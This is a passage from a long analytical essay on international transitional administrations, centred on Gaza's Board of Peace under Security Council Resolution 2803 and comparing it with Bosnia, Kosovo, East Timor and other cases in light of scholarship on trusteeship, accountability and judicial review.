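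Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said in Sarajevo that the EU and the United States both want the Office of the High Representative closed (Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026)), but there is no date for closing it. The EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026) still ties the High Representative's work to the "5+2 agenda", which the Peace Implementation Council drew up in 2008. Bosnia has to meet five objectives, including dividing up state property and securing the rule of law. It also needs a signed association agreement with the EU, which it has had since 2008, and a favourable assessment of the political situation by the Steering Board. Requiring that assessment leaves the decision with the governments that run the office. Because closure also depends on the objectives, any Bosnian party that wants the High Representative to stay, or wants him as an excuse, has a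 reason to leave one unmet.

The British peer Christopher Geidt has proposed appointing one last High Representative, with a single task and a firm deadline (Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026)). The Peace Implementation Council abandoned an earlier deadline. In 2006 it decided to close the High Representative's office in June 2007, but it postponed the closure because Bosnia did not seem stable enough, and in 2008 it replaced the date with conditions for closure.

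## Gaza: the Board of Peace authorised in 2025

In November 2025 the Security Council endorsed the Board of Peace, an international authority meant to oversee Gaza, a Palestinian territory of about two million people between Israel and Egypt. Like Bosnia's High Representative, the Board is not part of the UN. Hamas, the Islamist movement that had governed Gaza since 2007, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. In the war that followed, Israeli forces killed tens of thousands of Palestinians and destroyed much of the territory. A ceasefire took effect on 10 October 2025 as the first phase of a twenty-point plan from the US president, Donald Trump. The plan also proposed the Board, with Trump as its head.

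### What the Council authorised

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2803 (2025)* on 17 November 2025 by thirteen votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. The resolution welcomes the Board as "a transitional administration with international legal personality", so it can make agreements in its own name. The Board is to set the framework for rebuilding Gaza and coordinate the funding. It keeps this role until the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, has "satisfactorily completed" a programme of reforms and can take back control. The resolution does not specify who decides when the reforms are complete.

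The Board and its member states may set up bodies to:

- run a transitional administration, which includes supervising a committee of Palestinian technocrats;
- rebuild Gaza and revive its economy;
- coordinate and deliver public services and aid;
- help people move in and out of Gaza;
- carry out any additional tasks that the plan requires.

The committee is to run the civil service day to day, and Hamas may have no part in governing. The resolution also authorises a temporary International Stabilization Force, which may use "all necessary measures" to disarm armed groups, protect civilians and train a Palestinian police force. The Board gives it strategic guidance and must find its commander acceptable. Israeli troops are to withdraw in stages as Gaza is demilitarised, but may stay in a security perimeter. The resolution does not name Chapter VII, but it finds a threat to regional peace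 and uses the Council's standard phrase for permitting the use of force. Lawyers generally treat the stabilization force's mandate as a Chapter VII one.

The authorisation runs to 31 December 2027. To continue after that, the Board needs a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. The expiry date avoids the problem that has kept UNMIK open in Kosovo, where ending the mission requires a resolution that a permanent member can veto. Before that date, however, the Council could withdraw the Board's mandate only if the United States agreed.

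The Council also "requests" a written report from the Board every six months. It did not ask for audited accounts.

Several members had doubts about the text. According to the UN's record of the meeting, *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025), China's representative said it was vague about the Board's structure, membership and terms of reference, and that Palestine was "barely visible" in it. Slovenia voted in favour but also wanted clear terms of reference. They had reason to ask for more detail, because the Board did not yet have a charter.

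### The charter of January 2026

The charter appeared two months later. The Polish research institute OSW contrasts two versions of the Board. In the peace plan, it was to settle the framework for Gaza and oversee the funding. The version that the US administration presented on 16 January 2026, when it invited the leaders of around 60 states to join, was to promote stability and lawful government in any area affected or threatened by conflict. Magid (2026), in *Full text*, published the charter in The Times of Israel and pointed out that it does not mention Gaza. Trump ratified the charter in Davos on 22 January. The White House's announcement, *President Trump Ratifies Board of Peace in Historic Ceremony* (2026), still presented the Board mainly as a project for Gaza.

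The Board's wider purpose does not expand its legal powers. Just Security's *Establishing the Board of Peace* (2026), a legal analysis of the charter, explains that the Board cannot compel anyone to act and could not authorise troops outside Gaza without the host state's consent or another Security Council resolution.

Inside the organisation, nearly all power belongs to the chairman. The charter gives the post to Donald J. Trump by name and sets no term, so he could keep it after he leaves the presidency. He chooses his own successor. He can be replaced only if he resigns or if the Executive Board unanimously finds him incapacitated, and he appoints the members of that board and can dismiss them. He can also:

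- refuse to approve any decision of the member states, and veto any decision of the Executive Board;
- issue directives on the Board's behalf;
- create or dissolve its subsidiary bodies;
- block any amendment to the charter;
- decide what the charter means.

The Special Representatives of 1999 and Bosnia's High Representative had the last of these powers too.

States join the Board only at the chairman's invitation, for up to three years, and he decides whether to renew their membership. The three-year limit does not apply to a state that pays more than a billion dollars in cash in the first year. He can expel a member unless two thirds of the members object. According to Just Security, he withdrew Canada's invitation after a speech by its prime minister, Mark Carney.

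The Board's members have some leverage because they vote on budgets and senior appointments, they can leave at any time, and nobody can make them pay. If the chairman lost the Gulf states' support, the Board would lose much of its promised money. But this gives influence only to governments with money to offer, not to people in Gaza.

The Board dissolves at the end of each odd-numbered year unless the chairman renews it by 21 November. The first such date is 31 December 2027, the day the UN mandate expires. If the Security Council refused to extend the mandate, Trump, as chairman, could still renew the Board, but it would no longer have the Council's authority in Gaza.

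In June 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told senators that the administration would turn the Board into an international nongovernmental organisation. Wisdorff's *The Board of Peace*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that critics see this as a way to avoid oversight by Congress. It would be strange for a private body to supervise a territory under a Security Council mandate, and the resolution did not provide for it.

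### Compared with the missions of 1999

UNMIK and UNTAET were organs of the UN, while the Board is a separate organisation that exercises authority that the Security Council gave it. Most of the other differences between them follow from this.

| | UNMIK and UNTAET | Board of Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Head | A Special Representative whom the Secretary-General appointed and could replace | A chairman whom the charter names and nobody outside the Board can remove |
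| Reports to the Council | The Secretary-General wrote them | The Board writes its own |
| End of mandate | None in Kosovo; fixed dates in East Timor | 31 December 2027 |
| Troops | A separate NATO-led force in Kosovo; UN troops within the mission in East Timor | A force under the Board's strategic guidance |
| Money | UN members' compulsory dues paid for the missions, and donors for much local administration | Voluntary contributions only |
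| Local role at the start | Advisory councils | A Palestinian committee that is to run daily administration under the Board's supervision |
| Political goal | Undecided in Kosovo; independence in East Timor | Return to a reformed Palestinian Authority, then perhaps a "credible pathway" to statehood |
| Residents' complaints | An Ombudsperson and later an advisory panel in Kosovo; very little in East Timor | Neither the resolution nor the charter provides for any |

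The Gaza design improves on the 1999 UN administrations in two ways. It has an end date, which Kosovo lacked, and on paper it puts Palestinians in charge of schools, clinics and municipal services from the first day. In East Timor, Sérgio Vieira de Mello took nine months to give Timorese ministers half the cabinet posts.

The Board is supervised less closely than UNMIK and UNTAET were. When problems arose in either mission, the Secretary-General could replace its head or send an outsider, such as Kai Eide, to review it. He has no such power over the Board, and the resolution does not require the Board to give him any information.

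The conditions attached to self-government resemble "standards before status" in Kosovo. Qerimi, in *Imagining Gaza, Thinking Kosovo*, warns that such conditions lose legitimacy if they do not lead to a political decision. He is a law professor in Pristina who helped argue Kosovo's case at the International Court of Justice, and he thinks Kosovo's administration worked in the end, despite its faults. His three lessons for Gaza are to involve local people early, link conditions to real political progress, and leave on time. These are sensible, but he sees UNMIK's main success as a statehood that the Council never approved. Palestinians could not easily repeat that while Israeli troops hold much of the territory.

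The 1999 missions also had a practical advantage over the Board of Peace. When the UN took over, Serbian forces had left Kosovo and Indonesian forces were leaving East Timor, whereas neither Israel nor Hamas has left Gaza.

### The argument over delegation

States gave the Security Council its powers by treaty, subject to the treaty's voting rules and limits. The UN has no army of its own, so the Council has long let others carry out its decisions. Lawyers widely accept this practice, but many say the Council must keep enough control to supervise whoever exercises its powers and to take those powers back. Otherwise, an outside body could use the Council's authority without the limits under which states granted it.

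*The Security Council as Architect?* (Southey, 2025) argues that the Board's autonomy strains this principle. The resolution sets no criteria for choosing the Board's members, does not guarantee Palestinians a seat, and creates no UN oversight of the body that will supervise Gaza's administration. The paper also notes that the UN had never worked through a body chaired by the head of state of a permanent member.

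Ayesha Naz goes further in *A Veto You Can’t See*, a JURIST commentary published after the charter. She concludes that the Board answers only to its chairman, unlike a subsidiary organ, which answers to the Council that created it. She wants the General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice whether the Council may confer such authority. She also thinks the Council's ten elected members should refuse to support future similar bodies without yearly financial disclosure, a transparent process for appointing leaders, and a sunset clause, under which a power lapses on a set date unless renewed.

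Naz overstates the Board's independence a little. Resolution 2803 has an end date, and Russia or China could use its expiry to demand changes in 2027. But a deadline two years away does little to correct a particular decision, and until then the chairman's government can veto any attempt to intervene. Janelle Diller, in The Global's *Co-regulation or Outsourcing?* (2026), asks whether the UN is sharing the task with the Board or has outsourced its responsibilities.

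Defenders of the delegation to the Board can cite the Council's authorisation of KFOR and its repeated endorsement of Bosnia's High Representative. In the Behrami and Saramati cases, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the Council had kept ultimate control of KFOR, despite the force's open-ended mandate. The delegation to the Board might well be lawful under that undemanding test. The precedents are less helpful on civil government, because KFOR was a military force beside a UN administration and Bosnia had elected governments throughout.

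Their main reply, as Wisdorff reports it, is that the Board is the only viable framework because no alternative offers comparable political leverage or resources. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have joined it. Before the vote, the US representative told the Council that a vote against the resolution was "a vote to return to war". Panama's representative, who voted in favour, said the perfect was the enemy of the good. In *UN Security Council Resolution 2803 and the Comprehensive Plan*, the Israeli think tank JCFA also praised the non-UN design for making Israel's withdrawal depend on verified demilitarisation.

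There is a good practical reason to accept American leadership. Aid cannot reach Gaza on any scale without Israel's cooperation, and Israel was unlikely to cooperate with the rival draft Russia had circulated, which would have placed the stabilisation force within UN peacekeeping. But this does not explain why the resolution required neither an outside audit nor a complaints office, since neither would have delayed aid deliveries.

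### Palestinian positions

The Palestinian Authority welcomed the resolution, as EBU Spotlight's *UN Security Council backs Trump's plan for 'New Gaza'* (2025) reports. Southey cites Russia's explanation that it withheld its veto partly because of the Authority's position. The Authority stood to gain because the resolution names it as Gaza's eventual government, though on conditions it does not control.

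The Palestinian Authority's welcome is weak evidence that people in Gaza consented. Hamas drove the Authority out of Gaza in 2007, and Palestinians last elected a parliament in 2006. Gaza's residents did not get a vote on the plan, whereas the East Timorese had at least voted for the transition that the UN then managed. Hamas accepted the ceasefire but rejected the resolution as foreign guardianship. On 30 July 2026, however, the Palestinian factions agreed to disarm permanently under a verification process and to hand over civilian and security authority to the technocratic committee, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel has only partly met Gaza commitments* (2026).

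Critics object most to the conditions on statehood. In July 2024 the International Court of Justice advised that Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful and that the Palestinians have an inalienable right to self-determination. Southey argues that the resolution turns this right into a privilege that Palestinians must earn, and makes the Board the gatekeeper. Francesca Albanese, the UN's independent expert on human rights in the territory, called the arrangement a "security-first, capital-driven model of foreign control". Sierra Leone's representative told the Council that the Palestinians' right to statehood could not be suspended or made conditional, but his government voted for the resolution in order to protect the ceasefire.

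Others fear that a separate administration will permanently divide Gaza from the West Bank. The 2024 opinion treats the two, along with East Jerusalem, as a single territory, but the resolution provides no procedure for reuniting them beyond the Authority's promised return.

Palestinians have no seat on the Board of Peace, although Israel is a member. A second body, the Gaza Executive Board, directs policy for the territory. The Board of Peace's *Gaza Executive Board* page lists fourteen people, including ministers from Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the head of Egyptian intelligence, Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner, the former British prime minister Tony Blair and several investors. None of the fourteen is Palestinian. Palestinians serve only at the level below, on the committee that the Board supervises.

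### What had happened by December 2026

The Board had not begun to govern Gaza. Its Palestinian committee, led by the former deputy minister Ali Shaath, was formed in January 2026, and Palestinian factions helped agree on its members. The committee then got stuck in Egypt, which Wisdorff attributes to lack of money, security risks and, reportedly, Israel's refusal to let it in. *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza* (Lee and Amiri, 2026) reports that Israel was still keeping the committee out in mid-November.

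The two sides that had fought the war controlled the territory. By July, Israeli troops were present in at least 60 per cent of Gaza, more than the 53 per cent specified in the ceasefire terms. Armed groups kept effective control of much of the rest, and the UN and other aid organisations provided many of the services people depended on.

The stabilisation force had made little more progress. JURIST reports that officials had envisaged 20,000 troops, but that by July Israel had approved only 200, for a trial near Rafah in the south. Indonesia had made the largest pledge but put it on hold after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On 29 November, under American pressure, Israel signed an agreement with the Board on the force's legal status. Albania, Morocco and Kosovo have signed commitments to send soldiers, according to Israelinfo's *Младенов доложил СБ ООН о «прогрессе» с Израилем*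 (2026). Nobody has announced a deployment date.

The Board was also short of money. At its first meeting, in Washington in February 2026, the United States pledged 10 billion dollars and other states, mainly in the Gulf, pledged about 7 billion. By July very little of this had arrived, and none of it from the United States. In August The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump told US Congress to provide $206 million* (2026) described letters to Congress about funds for the stabilisation force. The 206 million dollars was about 2 per cent of the American pledge.

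In September the Board proposed a six-month recovery plan costing 2.45 billion dollars. Reuters' *Trump's Board of Peace to unveil $2.45 billion Gaza recovery plan* (2026) lists temporary housing, rubble removal and hospital repairs among the plan's 66 projects. Estimates of the full cost of reconstruction reach 70 billion dollars. In its November report the Board still complained of funding shortfalls, and there seems to be no public account of how much it has received and spent in total.

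A World Bank fund for Gaza may not fill that gap. Wisdorff explains that the Bank acts only as a "limited trustee", so it passes money on but is not responsible for how the Board spends it. Under the charter, the Executive Board sets up the financial controls, and the chairman can veto its decisions.

The Board has, however, reported on time. Nickolay Mladenov, a former Bulgarian minister and UN envoy who is its High Representative for Gaza, sent the first report in May 2026. He named Hamas's refusal to disarm as the main obstacle, and Hamas replied that this excused Israel's daily violations of the ceasefire. The second report, of 12 pages, went to the Council in November and blamed both sides, according to *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas* (Cornwell, 2026). In it, the Board criticised Israeli restrictions on supplies and asked Israel to decide on the return of civilian police.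 It also warned that there would be "no administration to deploy" if the ceasefire collapsed.

The Board, chaired by Trump, was therefore willing to criticise Israel, which some of its opponents would not have expected. But according to news agencies, the November report dealt mostly with failures by Israel, Hamas and the donors. To be accountable, the Board must also disclose and justify its own decisions, including its spending.

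Mladenov had threatened to hand the mandate back to the Security Council if Israel kept blocking the plan, according to Israelinfo. He briefed the Council on 30 November, a day after Israel signed the agreement on the force and approved the entry of some winter supplies. He said Israel had met only part of its commitments and urged it to stop strikes that were not a response to an immediate threat. He also called on Hamas to stop all terrorist activity and leave hospitals and other civilian sites. The Jerusalem Post reports that the US ambassador, Mike Waltz, also criticised both Israel and Hamas. Pressure from Washington seems to have influenced Israel more than the Council's authority did.

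The Board has taken at least one position that could affect residents directly. In July it declared that UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, "has no place in the new Gaza" (The Jewish Chronicle, *‘No place in the new Gaza’ for Unrwa says Board of Peace*, 2026). The General Assembly created UNRWA, which has run schools and clinics in Gaza for decades. Israel accuses it of ties to Hamas, and the United States had already asked governments to fund the Board instead. Residents had no say in the Board's position, and the Board had no working administration to take over the agency's services.

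### Where a resident could complain

A resident of Gaza who wanted to challenge a decision of the Board would have no obvious way to do so. The charter's clause on disputes covers only those among the Board's members, entities and staff, and leaves the final interpretation to the chairman. The Board does not appear to have set up an ombudsperson, a claims office or a complaints panel.

The Board's charter provides for the privileges and immunities that the Board and its staff need, through agreements with the states where they work. Resolution 2803 permits such arrangements for the stabilisation force. Wisdorff writes that the Board reportedly intends to shield its members and security forces from prosecution over their work in Gaza. Because the Board is outside the UN, even the UN's internal claims process, which failed the families in Mitrovica, would probably not apply to it.

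Foreign courts might offer a little more once troops arrive. Albania is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so anyone Albanian soldiers detained could try to bring a case before the European Court of Human Rights. The court might still attribute the soldiers' conduct to the Board or the UN, and it has no jurisdiction over either. A resident who lost a home to one of the Board's rebuilding projects could not even try to bring such a case.

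## What the cases share, where they differ, and how they have been judged

The table compares the six administrations on seven points. A complaint here means a complaint against the administration itself.

| | West New Guinea, 1962–63 | Eastern Slavonia, 1996–98 | Bosnia, from 1995 | Kosovo, from 1999 | East Timor, 1999–2002 | Gaza, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Dutch–Indonesian treaty and a General Assembly resolution | Local agreement and the Security Council | Peace treaty, read more broadly from 1997 | Security Council | Security Council | Security Council, for a body outside the UN |
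| Consent of the governed | None | Serb leaders signed, under threat | Leaders signed the treaty; no vote on the wider powers | No vote | Voted for a UN-run transition, but not on its form | No vote; the Palestinian Authority agreed, Hamas objected |
| Agreed end | Transfer to Indonesia | Return to Croatia | No agreed point of completion | None | Independence | Return to a reformed Palestinian Authority; statehood left open |
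| Rule for ending | Any date from 1 May 1963 | One year, two at most | Supervising governments decide whether conditions are met | Continues until the Council votes to end it | Fixed dates, renewable | Lapses on 31 December 2027 unless renewed |
| Who could hear a complaint | No independent body | The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, over an arrest | Constitutional Court, over imposed laws but not dismissals | Ombudsperson, then an advisory panel | A weak ombudsperson and an inspector | Nobody so far |
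| Did the ruling bind? | – | Yes | Yes, over laws | No | No | – |
| Outcome | Punctual handover, then a sham vote | Peaceful handover; many Serbs left | Peace; office still open | Independence without the Council's approval; mission still open | Independence, a breakdown in 2006, then a stable democracy | Had not begun to govern by December 2026 |

None of the six populations chose its administrator. The East Timorese came closest, and elsewhere any consent came from leaders or from other states.

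The UN left West New Guinea, Eastern Slavonia and East Timor within three years, after the states involved had agreed on what would follow. There was no such agreement in Bosnia or Kosovo, where the international offices are still open. Agreement probably mattered more than end dates, since governments can easily set a date once they know what comes after it. Gaza has a deadline of December 2027 but no full agreement, so it will show what a deadline can achieve by itself. Leaving on time also doesn't make the outcome just, as the Papuans found in West New Guinea.

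Two courts could bind an administrator, and he had created neither of them. In Kosovo, UNMIK set up an Ombudsperson and an advisory panel, but these could only make recommendations.

East Timor became the most successful state even though its people had almost nowhere to complain, while Kosovo had the most elaborate arrangements for complaints and a much worse record. The case for independent review therefore has to rest on what happens to people such as the bus bombing suspects and the families in the Mitrovica camps, rather than on a claim that it produces stable countries.

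### Chesterman: admit the autocracy and say when it ends

Chesterman asks whether a period of benevolent foreign autocracy can prepare a territory for legitimate and lasting self-government. In the book version of his study, he tentatively answers yes, if the administration has a realistic plan, troops from a powerful state or coalition, and plenty of time and money. He thinks most missions have suffered from three contradictions between their aims and their methods.

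The administrations' means were inconsistent with their ends, because an administrator cannot easily teach self-government while withholding it. Chesterman argues that local control is the goal of transitional administration and cannot be the means of achieving it. Once an administrator has transferred a power, however, local politicians should be free to use it, subject only to the law. Kosovo's 2001 Assembly lacked this freedom, since its bills became law only when the Special Representative signed them.

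Funding was also inadequate. Donors promised Cambodia 880 million dollars in June 1992 but had paid only 200 million by the time a new government took office in September 1993, and 460 million by the end of 1995. Chesterman would like the UN to pay for reconstruction from its compulsory dues wherever it governs. He doubts that states will agree, so he suggests pooled funds or at least a system for tracking whether promised money arrives.

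Finally, the means were sometimes inappropriate, because foreigners set standards that the territory could not sustain. The Red Cross faced this problem at the main hospital in Dili, East Timor's capital. Poorer care after the foreigners left would disrupt patients' lives, but lowering standards early meant that some people who could have been treated would suffer. The Red Cross handed over the hospital almost a year before independence.

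Chesterman wants states to be honest about who holds power, to have clear aims, and to be clear about how much they must commit. He proposes that the Security Council set up a committee for each administration, modelled on those that monitor sanctions. He admits that being clear about the commitment can discourage states from taking part. Governments sent troops to Bosnia for a nominal twelve months, and might not have sent them at all if they had expected to stay for a decade.

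His account explains much of the resentment in East Timor, where ministers took blame for decisions they did not control. It is less helpful for Kosovo, where the Council's members left the goal vague because they could not agree on one. Insisting on clarity in June 1999 might have prevented them from passing a resolution at all. Officials' honesty about being autocrats also does little for individuals with grievances, such as people those officials have detained. *'We, the Redeemers'* (Goldsmith, 2005), a review of Chesterman's book, quotes its foreword on this point, which says that a benevolent autocracy "is, after all, still an autocracy".

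### Caplan: keep the powers and add a reviewer

Richard Caplan, a political scientist, compared Bosnia, Eastern Slavonia, Kosovo and East Timor in a 2005 book. Vogel (2006), in *International Governance of War-Torn Territories*, a review of the book under the same title, lists the four things that Caplan thinks success depends on:

- favourable circumstances, such as cooperative neighbours;
- clear aims that local people find attractive;
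- the type of mission, since one that only supervises is easier for local politicians to obstruct than one that governs;
- a mission with unified authority and good coordination.

Caplan concludes that circumstances often matter at least as much as what the administrator does. In Bosnia, new governments in Serbia and Croatia and the prospect of joining the EU probably helped as much as the High Representative did. This should make administrators modest about their successes, and it weakens the argument that good results prove they needed unchecked power.

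Caplan accepts that international rule has to use undemocratic methods. But he worries that administrators answer to the governments that fund them, which gives them a reason to put efficiency ahead of training local people. Vogel finds the discussion of ombudspersons among the most interesting parts of Caplan's book. An ombudsperson can hold officials to standards of good conduct without taking away any of the administrator's powers.

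Kosovo's experience suggests that this is too little. Having an Ombudsperson did not reduce UNMIK's powers, and executive detention continued after he condemned it. The Venice Commission's options for stronger review in 2004 included a court with binding judgments, but the worst abuses had begun much earlier. By the end of 2000, UNMIK had overridden the judge in Zeqiri's case and received the study that recommended moving the camp residents. If review is meant to stop such harm, it has to start when the administration does, even if only a few judges are available.

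### Wilde and Bain: the wrong is in the relationship

The idea behind trusteeship is older than the UN. In 1861 John Stuart Mill, an English philosopher who spent most of his career at the East India Company, defended a "government of leading-strings" for peoples he considered unready to rule themselves. Leading strings were straps that parents used to hold up a child who was learning to walk. Willner-Reid, who takes the title of his thesis from Mill, thinks the premises are still the same even though the language has changed.

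William Bain, a scholar of international relations, objects to those premises in *In Praise of Folly* (2006). He distinguishes a contract, whose parties consent to its terms, from a trust, in which a trustee decides on the other party's behalf, as a parent does for a small child. Bain argues that trusteeship between equals is coercive and rules out consent. He thinks the defenders of international administration have corrupted ordinary language by describing subjection to foreign rule, once called a denial of human dignity, as the promotion of human rights.

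Bain's argument does not depend on trustees having bad motives. Lang (2004), in *Between Anarchy and Society*, a review of Bain's earlier book, praises its fair treatment of the history of trusteeship. For example, some people who wanted Britain to take responsibility for Africans in the nineteenth century hoped to atone for the slave trade. Bain still concludes that trusteeship is "imperial by nature", and that people deserve respect because they are human, not because respect leads to peace or prosperity.

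Ralph Wilde, a professor of international law at University College London, reaches a similar position through law. According to the publisher's synopsis at the bookseller Blackwell's, his 2008 book argues that international organisations took over the civilising mission after decolonisation and made trusteeship respectable again. He applied the argument to the Board of Peace in Middle East Eye's *UN resolution on Gaza imposes 'illegal trusteeship' over Palestinians* (2025). He says the right of self-determination was a repudiation of trusteeship, and replacing an abusive trustee with another does not satisfy it. He argues that the Security Council cannot authorise a breach of that right because it is a fundamental norm. In his view, even an agreement by Palestinian representatives would be void, because Israel had coerced them through its unlawful use of force.

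Wilde's case is stronger in Gaza than in Kosovo. The International Court of Justice had already affirmed the Palestinians' right to self-determination, whereas in Kosovo Albanians and Serbs disagreed about which people had the right to decide. Removing UNMIK in the summer of 1999 would have left many towns under mayors installed by the Kosovo Liberation Army, and the Serbs in those towns with even less protection, so it would not simply have let the residents govern themselves. Bain's objection also has less force in East Timor, because of the 1999 vote.

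A middle position treats consent as one of several conditions for trusteeship. *Whose Brother's Keeper?*, an article on trusteeship and the Palestinian territories, proposes three: the consent of the local population, broad international approval and participation, and a lack of local institutions able to govern. It concludes that the Palestinian territories do not meet these conditions.

### Where the judgments really part

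Chesterman's and Caplan's views are compatible. An administrator could call himself an autocrat, publish a date for leaving and still be subject to independent review. Chesterman would judge the mission a success if it left behind a legitimate government that lasted, while Caplan would look for local institutions that could take over and would also consider how officials had behaved during the mission.

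Scholars disagree mainly over whether success of that kind can justify the rule that produced it. Bain says it cannot, so better schools or a stable successor state would not change his verdict. Wilde agrees, at least where a people has a right to self-determination, and for him success would be the end of foreign rule. Evidence about results can therefore count against Chesterman and Caplan, but it cannot refute Bain or Wilde. Critics of Bain and Wilde have to argue instead that a people may consent to such rule, or that in some emergencies nobody is able to give or refuse consent.

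### Does international rule work?

The best-known statistical test is *Why International Trusteeship Fails* (2014), by the American political scientists David Lake and Christopher Fariss. They started from the theory that a legitimate outside authority should leave a more capable state behind. They thought this theory ignored the interests of the trustee and of local politicians, and they predicted that trusteeship would fail.

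To test this, they matched countries under trusteeship with similar countries that were not, and judged each state's capacity by the public services it provided. They found no evidence that the countries under trusteeship developed more capacity or provided better services than the others.

Krasner and Risse (2014) summarise the study's explanation in *External Actors, State-Building, and Service Provision in Areas of Limited Statehood*, their introduction to the journal issue in which the study appears. An outside ruler upsets the local balance of power. Voters in the donor countries may not support large spending for many years, and a UN mandate may carry little weight with the people it covers. If the trustee provides good services, it can weaken the local government that replaces it, which may look worse by comparison.

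The study is good evidence against the confident claim that trusteeship builds strong states, but weaker evidence about Kosovo and East Timor in particular.

The data cover many missions that did not govern. According to Krasner and Risse, the data include missions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which do not need the host country's consent, and missions under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, which do. Most UN missions of either kind have worked beside an existing government. Only a handful have replaced one, too few for statistics to detect a moderate effect.

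Matching can also account only for differences that researchers can measure. The UN usually takes over a territory because its institutions have collapsed, so a country that looks similar in the data may have been in better shape, which would make trusteeship look less useful than it was. But powerful states also choose places they care about, which could bias the comparison the other way. Chesterman notes that the UN had set up no major transitional administration in Africa, where the need was probably greatest, and that Kosovo received 25 times as much money per person as Afghanistan. Researchers cannot observe Kosovo in 1999 without UNMIK or run an experiment that assigns foreign rule at random.

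Public services such as schools are also only one measure of a mission. Others include whether it prevented massacres and whether it locked people up without trial, and a mission may do well on one measure and badly on another.

Consent may affect the results. In the same journal issue, Aila Matanock found that Chapter VI missions significantly reduced violence. The two studies do not show that consent made the difference, because she measured violence, not services, and a government willing to invite the UN may have an easier conflict to manage. Krasner and Risse nevertheless conclude that agreed arrangements are more likely to work than imposed ones. They allow that people may support a trusteeship they did not help to create if the outsiders have expelled a foreign ruler, as in East Timor.

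Comparisons of a few cases give more detail but have similar limits. Howard paired Kosovo with East Timor because both were small, poor territories that wanted independence and came under UN rule in the same year. Kosovo received over 14 billion dollars in aid, nearly three times as much as East Timor, but made less progress. She blames much of this on divided leadership, and counts nine heads of the UN mission in Kosovo between 1999 and 2013, compared with one in East Timor.

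The two territories also differed in their final status, the depth of their ethnic conflict and their natural resources. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of unified command from that of an agreed goal, and Howard acknowledges that such research designs have more possible causes than cases. The ranking also depends on the measure. East Timor has the better democratic record, but Kosovo's income per head is now several times as high.

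Her comparison does count against a proposal by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin that interested neighbours lead such missions instead of the UN. Kosovo's European neighbours had strong interests and spent heavily, but the results were disappointing. In East Timor, the neighbours' interest in oil and gas had long worked against the population.

Wider studies of foreign state-building are also discouraging. *Imperial Designs, Empirical Dilemmas* argues that foreign rulers depend on the institutions they find. This helps explain success in Germany and Japan after 1945, and it means the places most in need of help are the hardest to improve. Lake's later book, which IGCC's *The Statebuilder's Dilemma* reviews, finds that state-building "fails more often than it succeeds". The review concentrates on Iraq and Afghanistan, which the United States had invaded, so it is less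 relevant to a UN mission that most residents welcomed.

### Three causes of failure

A failure rate does not show what went wrong. One way to find out is to imagine that a possible cause was absent and ask whether the failure would still have happened.

Some failures came from a **lack of knowledge or capacity**. One was UNMIK's decision to apply the laws of the 1990s in Kosovo. Officials who knew Kosovo's lawyers would have expected them to refuse to use those laws, and UNMIK reversed the decision once it understood the problem. Much of the weak training in East Timor had the same cause. Chesterman points out that the UN could have asked Portuguese-speaking governments to lend experienced civil servants. The riots of March 2004 in Kosovo were only partly a failure of this kind. Better policing would have saved homes and perhaps lives, but it would not have removed the anger over Kosovo's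 undecided status.

**The interests of the mandating states** kept Kosovo's status unsettled and UNMIK open. More expertise would not have helped, because everyone on the Security Council understood the problem but its members wanted different results. The stalemate over closing the Office of the High Representative in Bosnia has the same cause. In West New Guinea the two governments reached agreement at the Papuans' expense, so the main conflict was between those states and the people whose future they were deciding. The trust fund for the Mitrovica families was nearly empty because governments were free to pay and chose not to. Political interests also explain most of the Board of Peace's early difficulties, because it cannot govern Gaza while the armed parties keep it out and donors withhold the money.

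**The rules made the administration judge of its own acts.** In the bus bombing case, the official who ordered the men's detention could also choose the people who reviewed it. UNMIK had trouble prosecuting the men because it lacked the capacity to turn its intelligence into evidence, but that does not explain why the official had this power over the review.

The camps began because of a lack of capacity and poor planning, but those failures do not explain why the camps continued after the 2000 study. The families stayed because moving them was expensive and nobody could make UNMIK pay. No powerful state had an interest in keeping them there. UNMIK later changed the rules of the panel that was hearing the families' complaint.

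Two more examples come from Bosnia. High Representatives dismissed officials, who could not appeal, and a separate UN police mission barred several hundred local officers from police work without an independent appeal. The European Stability Initiative's *Mount Olympus* investigates the police mission and accuses the UN's peacekeeping department of evading responsibility for the consequences. It attributes this behaviour to the lack of any system of accountability.

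State interests harmed the most people, because they determined the future of whole populations. The rules that let the administrations judge their own actions harmed fewer people but were much easier to change. UNMIK, for example, could let a judge release a prisoner without Russia and the United States first agreeing on Kosovo's future.

### Would review have crippled an emergency government?

Defenders of unchecked power have a serious argument. In the summer of 1999, Kosovo's administrator had to make hundreds of decisions with too few staff and almost no working courts. If every order had been open to challenge, he might have spent his time defending them in court. A court that ordered him to move the camp residents would also have been deciding how to spend a very small budget.

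This is a better argument for limiting judicial review than for having no review. Judges could leave general policy alone and let most orders stand until they had ruled. Detention cases need faster rulings, but Haekkerup's detention orders affected only a few people, and three international judges had already read the case file. For the camps, a court could at least have ordered UNMIK to publish the health warnings, which would have cost almost nothing.

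Some administrators worked under binding review. The Yugoslavia tribunal examined the arrest of Slavko Dokmanović in Eastern Slavonia and upheld it, and the mission still finished on time. Bosnia's Constitutional Court upheld the border police law in 2000, and High Representatives went on imposing laws for years afterwards. These cases are evidence against the claim that an administrator cannot govern if a judge can overrule him. However, the checks were partial and conditions were easier than in Kosovo's first months, so the cases do not prove that a full court would have worked there.

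As Chesterman suggests, UN officials probably resisted such checks because many of them had learned their work in relief operations, where delivering a hundred tonnes of rice to starving people matters more than procedure. He argues that procedure becomes more important when the same people govern a territory. Emergency also becomes a weaker justification over time. Haekkerup signed his first order in the bus bombing case in the same month that the Secretary-General told the Council the emergency phase was largely over.

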